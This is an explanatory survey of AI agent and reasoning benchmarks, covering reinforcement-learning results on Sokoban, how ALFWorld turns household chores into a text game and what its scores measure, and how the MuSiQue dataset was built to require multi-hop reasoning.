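Small models can reach high scores on small boards after reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the search described above and then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on 6×6 boards rose from 25.8% to 82.5%. The trained model also solved 70.1% of 8×8 boards, a size not included in its training, so the skill partly carried over.

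In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives the board as an image. It solved 11.7% of 6×6 puzzles before training and between 71.1% and 84.0% afterwards, depending on how the training method divided credit for a success among the moves that led to it. Fu and colleagues reached 84.3% with one training method that rewards varied solutions and 80.6% with another.

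These scores are close to those of GPT-6.1, but they come from different tests:

| Source and date | Model | Boards | Step limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, October 2025 | DeepSeek R1, no extra training | 6×6, one box | – | 96.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, October 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 6×6, one box | – | 82.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, October 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 8×8, one box | – | 70.1% |
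| Zhu and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 6×6, as images | – | 84.0% |
| Fu and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | – | – | 84.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-6.1, no extra training | 6×6 to 10×10, one to three boxes, as text | Three times the solver's solution | 85.3% |

A dash means the paper gives no figure alongside the score. Without a step limit, readers can't tell whether an agent that scored 84% solved its puzzles efficiently or wandered until it succeeded. Scores also depend on the number of boxes. When GPT-6.1 wrote whole plans from text, its success rate fell from 77.3% with one box to 53.3% with three.

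After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to copy 8,000 solutions from a solver, its turn-by-turn success rate on text boards fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. It sent more moves per turn and caused more deadlocks. Training the same model only to read boards from images raised its success rate on image boards from 5.8% to 20.4%. That gain came entirely from better reading, since the part of the model that does the reasoning stayed the same. Deadlocks ended about as many episodes as before.

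### When the model can write code or call a solver

A model that can run code doesn't have to plan the moves itself. It can write a breadth-first search, enter the board and let the program find the shortest solution. The test then measures how accurately the model describes the puzzle to the program.

Monti and colleagues tried a version of this with a planning program that reads PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A person had already written the part of the PDDL problem that gives the rules of the game. The model had to write the part that describes the particular puzzle, with the positions of the walls, player, box and target. It then passed this description to the planning program, read any error messages, and could try again until it had failed three times.

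Only GPT-5-mini could use the tools well enough for a full test. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had trouble writing coherent problems, using the tools or stopping at the right time. With the solver, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell more slowly as corridors got longer, but its average accuracy rose only modestly.

The failures came from GPT-5-mini's descriptions of the puzzles, not from the solver. In 320 attempts, the model made only seven errors that stopped the solver from reading the problem. Much more often, it wrote a valid description of the wrong puzzle. If a model describes a 50-square corridor as having 48 squares, the solver returns a correct solution to the 48-square corridor, and the box stops two squares short of the real target. GPT-5-mini did much worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although they are the same puzzles rotated. Monti and colleagues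 suggest that the many line breaks in a vertical corridor make it harder to read, and that numbering the rows and columns might help.

Outside help made a bigger difference in an earlier test on fuller Sokoban puzzles. Monti and colleagues cite results from 2025 in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10–12% of puzzles alone and about 43% with an external planner. The smaller o1-mini solved only about 10% even with the planner.

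## How does ALFWorld turn household chores into a text game, and what do its scores measure?

In 2020 an agent trained on all of ALFWorld's chores solved 35% of the games set in unfamiliar rooms. By 2026 the best agents solved about 97% of such games. These agents play only the text version, which leaves out most of what makes housework hard for a robot. Their scores also depend on set-up details, such as whether the prompt shows the exact wording of the commands an agent needs.

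### From a simulated room to a list of facts

ALFRED's chores take place in a 3D simulator. The robot receives camera images and acts through small movements, such as moving ahead, turning left, looking down or opening something. To make a text version, Shridhar and colleagues described each scene in PDDL, the planning language that GPT-5-mini had to write in SokoBench. For a player standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the game's hidden list of facts reads:

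```
at(player, microwave)
in(mug, microwave)
closed(microwave)
openable(microwave)
```

Rules in the same language define what each command changes. The command "open microwave" replaces `closed(microwave)` with `open(microwave)` and leaves the other facts unchanged. TextWorld, an engine for text games, then fills in a sentence template with the relevant facts, so the agent reads that the microwave is open and has a mug in it.

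In one comparison, agents trained at 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 in the simulator, because the text version has no graphics or physics to compute.

The scenes come from 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each room has fixed furniture and appliances, called receptacles, and movable objects such as apples and mugs. There are six types of task:

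| Task type | What the agent has to do | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it somewhere | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Find an object and switch on a lamp while holding it | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Find an object, wash it and put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | The same, with heating in a microwave | 459 | 16 | 23 |
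| Cool & Place | The same, with cooling in a fridge | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of the same kind in one place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

In the "seen" games, the type of chore, object, destination and room all match a training task, but the objects are in different places and their number may differ. The "unseen" games take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts, but use the same six types of chore as the training tasks. They therefore test whether an agent can do familiar types of chore in unfamiliar rooms.

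The split matters mainly for agents that trained on ALFWorld. Neither set should be more familiar than the other to a model that only receives the task in a prompt. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna solved 50% of the tasks in each set.

### A heating task, command by command

Each task has one of two wordings, chosen at random. A heating task might read "put a hot potato in diningtable" or "heat some potato and put it in diningtable". The second gives the steps in order, while the first leaves the agent to work out that it must heat the potato before putting it down.

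The game below is invented. It uses the first wording, and its replies follow the templates that Shridhar and colleagues published. The opening observation lists a cabinet, a countertop, a dining table, a fridge, a microwave and a sink, but not what is in or on them.

| Step | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | You arrive at loc 4. On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, and a mug 2. |
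| 2 | go to fridge 1 | You arrive at loc 9. The fridge 1 is closed. |
| 3 | open fridge 1 | You open the fridge 1. In it, you see a lettuce 1, and a potato 1. |
| 4 | take potato 1 from fridge 1 | You pick up the potato 1 from the fridge 1. |
| 5 | go to microwave 1 | You arrive at loc 12. The microwave 1 is closed. |
| 6 | heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the potato 1 with the microwave 1. |
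| 7 | go to diningtable 1 | You arrive at loc 2. On the diningtable 1, you see a bowl 1. |
| 8 | put potato 1 in/on diningtable 1 | You won! |

The agent used the first three commands to search, and found nothing useful with the first. It used the other five to carry out the chore. If the agent had skipped the microwave, it could still have put the potato on the table, but the game would have continued because the potato was cold.

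Two of these commands each stand for several actions in the simulator. "Go to fridge 1" becomes a series of forward movements, turns and camera adjustments, which a route-finding program plans from a map of the room. To heat a potato, the robot has to put it in the microwave, start the microwave and take the potato out again. In the text game, each of the two commands is a single step that always works if the agent is in the right place and holding the right thing.

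The game replies "Nothing happens" both to impossible commands and to ones it doesn't understand. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *TALES*, a collection of text-game tests, that this ambiguous reply caused the most common failure among the leading models they studied. An agent can hold only one object at a time. The models would pick up something loosely related to the task, then find the object they needed and fail to realise that they had to put the first one down.

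### Is the text game still an embodied test?

BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues built to make the move from text to the simulator, has three parts. One reads text and writes commands, another turns camera images into sentences like those in the game, and the third turns commands into robot movements. They trained the first part in text and then tested it in both settings. These are the results for BUTLER trained on all six task types together:

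| Setting | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect object recognition and instant movement | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with BUTLER's own object detector and route planner | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

The second row shows what BUTLER lost through differences between the text game and the simulator's physical rules. The text game may, for instance, let a player put a large pot in a small microwave. The drop to the third row is larger and comes from mistakes in seeing and moving. Even in the third row, BUTLER had a ready-made map of where the furniture was.

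Text training did help agents with simulator tasks in unseen rooms. In a separate comparison, with perfect recognition and movement, agents trained only in text solved 34.3% of these tasks, and agents trained only in the simulator solved 23.1%. In seen rooms, the text-trained agents did worse, solving 27.1% against 33.6% for the simulator-trained agents. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text let the agents learn the chores without also having to cope with physical failures.

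Most researchers who work with language models now use only the text game, as Cui and colleagues note. The game is still embodied in a limited sense, because the agent has a location, can handle only what is within reach and has to move around to find things out. But it doesn't have to recognise a potato or grip it, and it doesn't have to find a route to the fridge, since one command takes it from any receptacle to any other. The game therefore tests planning and search under some of the constraints of having a body. When BUTLER moved from the text game to the simulator, its success rate fell by about half in seen rooms and by about 70% in unseen ones. Better vision models would probably make that drop smaller today, but we can't tell by how much from a text score.

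### Finding the object and knowing what to do with it

An agent can fail by never finding the potato, or by finding it and not heating it. An overall success rate counts both failures the same. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate them.

Jev is a model that takes a list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. In ALFWorld, its input was the task, the history so far and every command the game would accept at that point, and it had 50 steps to finish. Yang and colleagues ran the 134 unseen games in three ways. In the first, Jev received only this input. In the second, a program tried every available command in a copy of the game and gave Jev the reply each one produced. In the third, Jev also received the new commands each option would make possible, such as washing a knife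 after going to the sink.

| Task type | Jev alone | With the next reply | With the next reply and new commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 58% | 96% | 96% |
| Pick Two & Place | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Examine in Light | 56% | 72% | 94% |
| Clean & Place | 19% | 42% | 77% |
| Heat & Place | 9% | 39% | 78% |
| Cool & Place | 5% | 19% | 81% |
| All | 31% | 59% | 87% |

Seeing the next reply makes searching much easier, because Jev can tell what is on a table before going there. With this help, Jev solved nearly all the games that only involve moving objects, so its earlier failures in those games were mostly failures of search. In the games that involve washing, heating or cooling, the same help raised the number solved from 9 to only 26 out of 75. Most of the failures in these games were about what to do with the object, and Jev solved 59 once it could see what the sink, microwave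 or fridge would let it do.

The separation isn't perfect, because the next reply can also help with carrying out the chore, and the list of new commands can reveal where an object is. The help depends on a copy of the game, so the 87% isn't comparable with an ordinary agent's score. But the extra information would have been little use without Jev's judgement. Given the same information, a simple rule that chose the option sharing the most words with the task solved 18 games.

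Yang and colleagues also tested single decisions by replaying games that ALFWorld's hand-coded expert had solved and prompting Jev for the next command at each point. In the seen games, Jev chose acceptably 93% of the time when the right command was to take, wash or put down an object. It was right only 36% of the time when the task didn't mention the next place to go but did mention another place. For example, when the task was "put a clean butterknife in drawer" and Jev was holding a dirty knife, it chose to go straight to the drawer.

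The wording of the task had a large effect on these decisions. Jev was right 68% of the time with wording such as "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", but only 6% of the time with "put a clean butterknife in drawer". Telling it the next subgoal raised the 6% to 92%. ALFWorld chooses between the two wordings at random, so the task description reveals part of the plan in only some games.

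Yang and colleagues tested only Jev, which is unusual because it doesn't reason in text before choosing. But ordinary language models show a similar pattern across task types. The first two rows and the last row below come from *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used the unseen games. The third row comes from Zhu and colleagues and covers the seen games.

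| Model | Pick | Pick Two | Examine | Clean | Heat | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 49.8% | 60.8% | 31.2% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 58.7% | 63.3% | 62.1% | 69.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.3% | 45.8% | 53.8% | 29.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ALFWorld | 98.4% | 89.8% | 88.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |

The three untrained models do best when they only have to find one object and put it somewhere. Search alone can't explain their other scores. Heating and cooling tasks both begin with finding an object in a kitchen, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 69.0% of the heating tasks and only 26.6% of the cooling tasks. A version of BUTLER trained only on cooling games solved 91% of the unseen ones in text in 2020, so the games aren't unusually hard in themselves. A model may be putting the object in the fridge as if that were enough to cool it,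 when the game requires the command "cool potato 1 with fridge 1". Success rates alone can't confirm this. The unseen set also has only 21 cooling games, so each one changes the score by almost five percentage points.

Fang and colleagues describe a failure that had nothing to do with search. GPT-4o had to put two remote controls in an armchair, but after finding the first one, it stored it in a cabinet "for safekeeping". The researchers call the resulting chain of errors irreversible, although the game would have let GPT-4o take the remote back out.

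How well an agent searches is harder to judge from single decisions. Yang and colleagues counted any receptacle that Jev hadn't yet checked as an acceptable place to look, and by that standard a random choice is right 48% to 74% of the time. Good search means looking in likely places first. Cui and colleagues found that the most successful agents did this, while weaker ones ran out of steps after examining irrelevant objects. But an agent can also find an object in the first place it looks by luck, and the success rate doesn't distinguish luck from good judgement.

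### How much depends on the examples in the prompt

The ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two solved games of the same type as the new task, with thoughts written between the commands. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) varied these examples but kept the test games the same. It tested the GPT-3.5 models on 134 games and the more expensive models on 60.

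| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All the thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase about taking a deep breath | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| One of the two examples from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 60% |
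| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Six examples, one of each task type | 32% | Prompt too long | 23.3% | 50% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the thoughts contribute little and that success depends mainly on how closely the examples resemble the new task. In their view, the models were adapting a stored solution and doing little reasoning.

The first part of this conclusion fits some models better than others. GPT-4 did far better without any thoughts, but Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 30% when a stock phrase replaced its thoughts, so they seem to have helped Claude, at least with these prompts.

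The fall to single figures is weaker evidence for the second part than it looks, because the prompt showed the valid commands only through its examples. For heating tasks, Bhambri and colleagues used examples of simply putting an object somewhere, which don't show the model that "heat potato 1 with microwave 1" is a valid command. For simple placing tasks, they used examples of examining an object under a lamp, which doesn't involve putting anything down. According to their list of substitutions, five of the six task types lacked an example of at least one command they needed. The exception was the two-object tasks, for which they used heating examples. A model could have had the right plan and still failed because it had to guess the wording of a command.

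Two smaller tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct avoid this problem. When the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two, the model's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object and place it, and the task was only to place one, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. In both tests, the examples contained every command the task needed, so these results better support the view that the model couldn't adapt a plan it had just read.

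Bhambri and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and furniture in the examples with synonyms. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% and GPT-4 from 26.7% to 10%, while the other two models lost less than seven points. But the replacement seems to have changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" even inside other words, because the example command for opening a refrigerator in the printed prompt reads "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". A model that copied this would get "Nothing happens" every time it tried to open something, so the drop may have more to do with the broken command than with synonyms.

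The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and later models seem to depend less on examples. Cui and colleagues gave their agents no solved games, only a short instruction that mentioned a "help" command. On 12 ALFWorld games with a limit of 100 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3% when it reasoned before each command.

### Badly formed commands and lists of valid ones

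GPT-4o failed every game in the tests by Bhambri and colleagues. It explained why its last command had failed or justified the next one before giving it, and the game couldn't parse these replies. The researchers chose not to write a program to extract the command, because the other models hadn't had that help. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 48.0% of the games. The two studies differed in other ways too, but a score of zero is clearly weak evidence about whether GPT-4o could plan a chore.

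The Claude models also scored zero with the original prompt. Claude 3 Opus reached 56.6% after Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra text, but the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to about 1%. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore make a comparison unfair.

Even BUTLER's score depended on how it handled rejected commands. When the game returned "Nothing happens", BUTLER tried up to five other wordings until one worked. Without these retries, it scored 19% instead of 40% in the seen text games because it kept repeating the same failed command.

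Many agents now avoid the problem by choosing from a list of commands the game will accept. The list also shows when the conditions for an action are met. For example, the option to heat a potato appears only when the agent is holding one at the microwave. The list omits "take" commands when the agent's hands are full, which prevents the mistake that Cui and colleagues saw most often.

Shridhar and colleagues tried such lists in 2020 and abandoned them. Their agents quickly overfitted to the training games without learning what objects were for or what had to be done first, and then solved nothing in the simulator, which provided no list. Neither Bhambri and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran the same language model with and without the list, which would be necessary to measure its effect. The closest evidence is the rise from 79 to 116 solved games when Jev could also see which commands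 would become valid next. An ordinary list doesn't include that information, so the increase doesn't measure how much an ordinary list helps. Jev had the ordinary list in all three runs and solved only 31% of the games with no further help.

### How close the best agents are to the ceiling

Researchers have brought ALFWorld scores close to 100% in two ways: by training a small model on the game, and by giving a larger model a better memory of what it has seen.

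Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on the unseen games from 16.2% to 94.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.1% to 90.6%. Shridhar and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning in 2020 and failed, because their agent built commands word by word from scratch. They estimated its chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random to be about 7 in 10^44. A modern language model already writes plausible commands some of the time, so it has some successes to learn from.

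Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and gave it a library of short written lessons drawn from its own failures. During training, they included or withheld each lesson at random to test whether it helped. They removed harmful lessons and retired those the model no longer needed. After a warm-up stage that used GPT-5.6-Luna, the model reached 98.4% on the seen games and 97.7% on the unseen ones. Without the library it still reached 96.1% and 95.3%, so most of the skill was in the model itself. The training also subtracted points for invalid commands, so part of the improvement may come from learning which commands the game accepts, as well as from better planning.

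Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, reached 97% on the 134 unseen games without extra training of the language model. Their system keeps a map of the objects and furniture the agent has seen and updates it after every observation. It also records the situations the agent has been in and warns the agent when it returns to one. Such loops are common. In 54 of the 92 games that Jev failed without help, its last ten commands included at most three different ones.

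In the same study, the larger Qwen3-235B scored 61% with an ordinary ReAct prompt and 97% with this memory. DeepSeek R1 also scored 97% with the memory, but had no ReAct score because of badly formed commands or loops. Li and colleagues limited the memory to the current game because the objects are in different places each time. Their method also includes the valid actions in each prompt, so memory may not account for the whole gain over other systems.

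The following scores are all for the unseen games, but the studies set different step limits and prompts:

| Source | Agent | Extra training or memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shridhar and colleagues | BUTLER, 2020 | Trained by imitating a hand-coded expert | 35% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 49.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | None | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-235B with ReAct | None | 61% |
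| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Map of the current game | 91% |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 94.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Map of the current game | 97% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Warm-up, reinforcement learning and a library of lessons | 97.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice, at 49.2% and 91%, and this difference between set-ups is larger than most differences between models. At the top of the table, an agent that scores 97% fails about four of the 134 games, which leaves little room to tell the best methods apart. These agents also do better than the hand-coded expert that provides ALFWorld's example solutions. When Yang and colleagues ran that expert for up to 60 steps, it solved 122 of the 134 games, or 91%.

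A high score after training on ALFWorld is weak evidence of what else a model can do. Zhu and colleagues also used AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. They trained Qwen3-4B on AppWorld with the same method, and it completed about a third of the standard tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, which had solved only half of the ALFWorld games, completed 83.9% with no extra training.

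## How was MuSiQue built so that a question needs several steps?

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by joining single-fact questions into longer ones. They kept a combination only if trained models usually failed to answer the second question without the answer to the first. This stopped the models of the time from using many of the shortcuts that had worked on earlier datasets, but models from 2026 answer about two-thirds of MuSiQue questions correctly even when one of the supporting paragraphs is missing.

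### Questions that need only the last hop

Much of the earlier work used HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset in which crowd workers wrote questions that were meant to need two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then find his novel. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can return that novel without identifying the author. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question whose paragraphs include three possible novels by different people, so the model has to identify the right author.

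Researchers usually score such answers by *answer F1*, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the model answers "Barack Obama" and the reference is "President Barack Obama", precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. An exact-match score would be zero. Papers usually give the average over all questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

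Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how well shortcuts work on HotpotQA. They trained a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from two of them. It scored 67, while the best model they compared it with scored 70. On 200 questions, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two supporting paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues also went through 100 questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops.

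Better distractors didn't solve the problem. When Min and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to fool their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) named this behaviour *disconnected reasoning* and devised a test for it. The test divides the supporting facts into two groups. The model answers once without the first group and once without the second. If the more confident of its two answers is correct, the model could have answered the question without connecting the groups. XLNet, a strong model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points.

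### Connected reasoning and the MuSiQue condition

*Connected reasoning* means that a model needs the answers to earlier hops to get later ones right. Trivedi and colleagues use a simple probability argument to explain why a dataset has to enforce it.

Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, so it completes all k hops with probability at most p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last hop without the earlier answers, with probability r, regardless of how many hops the question has. If p is 0.8, the limit p^k is 64% for two hops, 51% for three and 41% for four. A shortcut that works half the time is therefore worse than the full route for two hops, about as good for three and better for four. To give models a reason to carry out every hop, a dataset needs r to be less than p^k, which gets harder as questions get longer.

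The *MuSiQue condition* turns this aim into two tests using a trained question-answering model, M:

1. For every hop that depends on an earlier one, M fails if it doesn't have the earlier answer, even with all the paragraphs available.
2. For every hop, M fails if it has no paragraphs.

In symbols, let q_i be a single-hop question, a_i its answer and C the set of paragraphs. Let q_i^{m_j} be the same question with the answer to an earlier hop, q_j, masked out. The condition is

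M(q_i^{m_j}; C) ≠ a_i for every link from q_j to q_i, and

M(q_i; ∅) ≠ a_i for every hop q_i.

The HotpotQA example fails the first test because its last hop can be answered even with Vonnegut's name masked. The answer must be a satirical novel that someone is best known for, and the paragraphs mention only one such novel. The second test is needed because a model that already knows an answer doesn't have to read anything.

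### The eight construction steps

1. Trivedi and colleagues collected single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each question came with an answer and a paragraph containing it. They dropped a question if none of five trained models got even one word of the answer right, since this often means that the answer is mislabelled. They also dropped paragraphs with fewer than 20 or more than 300 words.
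2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to the first question is a named entity that appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Nujoma is the *bridge entity*. Three automatic checks tested whether both mentions referred to the same person or thing.
3. They filtered out disconnected pairs. Two models tried to answer each first question, or *head*, without a paragraph, and the head passed if their average F1 was below 0.5. The models then tried each second question, or *tail*, with the bridge entity masked. For this test they had the right paragraph and nine distractors. A tail passed if the average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models also didn't reliably identify the supporting paragraph. The filter kept 74.5% of heads and 26.5% of tails, and a pair survived only if both parts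 passed.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, in six shapes. To keep the questions varied, they used each bridge entity in at most 25 of them and each single-hop question in at most 100.
5. They divided the questions into training, development and test sets. No single-hop question, single-hop answer or supporting paragraph in the training set was supposed to appear in the other two sets.
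6. They added distractors to bring each question's paragraphs up to 20. The distractors came from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions, so a model couldn't pick out the useful paragraphs by their style or subject.
7. Crowd workers wrote the final questions. They saw the single-hop questions and the links between them, and first checked that the links were sound. They rejected about 8% of them. They then wrote one natural question that used every hop. Trivedi and colleagues chose 17 workers from 100 candidates and paid about $11,000 in total.
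8. They gave each question an unanswerable twin. The wording is the same, but the answer to one randomly chosen hop appears in none of the 20 paragraphs.

The filter in step 3 is slightly weaker than the MuSiQue condition, which requires the model to fail on every hop when it has no paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues ran this test only on heads because they reasoned that masking the bridge entity would already remove some of the tails that a model could answer from memory.

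The next table shows the six shapes. An arrow means that the next hop needs the answer before it.

| Shape | What the example asks | Answers along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops in a row | Who succeeded Namibia's first president | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Three hops in a row | The currency used where Billy Giles died | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
| Two separate hops leading to a third | When the business that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in Horndean's country | McDonald's and England → 1974 |
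| Four hops in a row | When Napoleon occupied the place of death of the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| Two separate hops leading to a third, then a fourth | How many Germans live in the former colony of Prazeres's country on Aruba's continent | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
| A chain of two hops and a separate hop, both leading to a fourth | When the captors of Malakoff reached Philipsburg's region | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and the French → 1625 |

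Most questions are simple chains. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 568 three-hop and 246 four-hop chains in the development set. The other 351 questions, about 15%, have a branch, so a model can work out some of the hops in either order.

The training and development sets also still share some material after step 5. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found 196 supporting documents that appear in both sets, and only 58.9% of development questions share no document with the training set. *ChainCheck* seems to have matched documents by title, while Trivedi and colleagues matched paragraphs, so some of the overlap may consist of different paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article.

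Some faults in the source questions also carried over. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) counts 6,404 single-hop questions behind the development set, 2,304 of them written in database shorthand such as "Green >> performer". The workers reworded these in ordinary language for the final questions, but the shorthand remains in the published list of hops. The same study used a language model to judge whether each supporting paragraph answered its hop. For hops where a search had found the supporting paragraph, the model judged that it did in 81.7% of cases. In the remaining 18.3%, the paragraph may depend on context that the dataset doesn't supply.

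### Size and human scores

The answerable version, MuSiQue-Ans, has 24,814 questions. MuSiQue-Full has twice as many because it adds the unanswerable twins.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

More than half of the development questions have only two hops, so an overall score says most about short chains.

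To measure human performance, Trivedi and colleagues gave 125 questions to three crowd workers each. The most common of the three answers scored an F1 of 78.0, and the answer closest to the reference gave an upper bound of 88.6. The workers were better at identifying the supporting paragraphs, with an F1 of 93.9. Some of the points they lost on answers must come from differences in wording, because they agreed with one another (84.1) more than with the reference answers.

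Some questions are also faulty. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled 80 questions, checked those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and found seven in which the question or reference answer was defective. One asks "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The only accepted answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, although Mahmoud Mirza is also correct. Another asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. If this sample is typical, at least 9% of MuSiQue questions have such faults, and a model that scores near 90 may have little room to improve.

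### How far the filters closed the shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues tested MuSiQue with models that lacked something that answering its questions should require. They compared the results with those on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset, using about 20,000 training questions from each. All figures are answer F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
|---|---|---|---|
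| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Score attainable by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

The shortcuts earned far fewer points on MuSiQue, but the unrestricted models also scored much lower, so the shortcuts could still achieve a large share of a model's score. The figures for disconnected reasoning come from a type of model that first selects the most relevant paragraphs and then answers from them. With access to all the supporting facts, it scored 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Disconnected reasoning could reach about 80% of each score. This comparison may be a little unfair to MuSiQue, because the test counts a success if any way of dividing the facts works,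 and longer questions offer more ways to divide them.

Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset with individual safeguards missing:

| Version of MuSiQue-Ans | One paragraph | Paragraphs without the question | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| No filter for disconnected pairs | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and development sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
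| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

The division into training and development sets mattered most. With a random division, a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, because the dataset reuses its material heavily. The 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different final answers, so a model can learn which answers tend to go with which paragraphs. The filter for disconnected pairs had the next largest effect, but some of that difference may come from the wording, since a program wrote the questions in the unfiltered version and people wrote the released ones.

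MuSiQue-Full, which pairs each question with an unanswerable version, is a much stricter test. A model scores on a pair only if it correctly judges whether each version is answerable, and its score is then its F1 on the answerable one. A model that finds its answer without using the missing fact will usually give the same answer to both versions and score zero. On the test set, the score of the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 on MuSiQue-Ans to 2.3 on MuSiQue-Full, and that of the paragraph-selecting model fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

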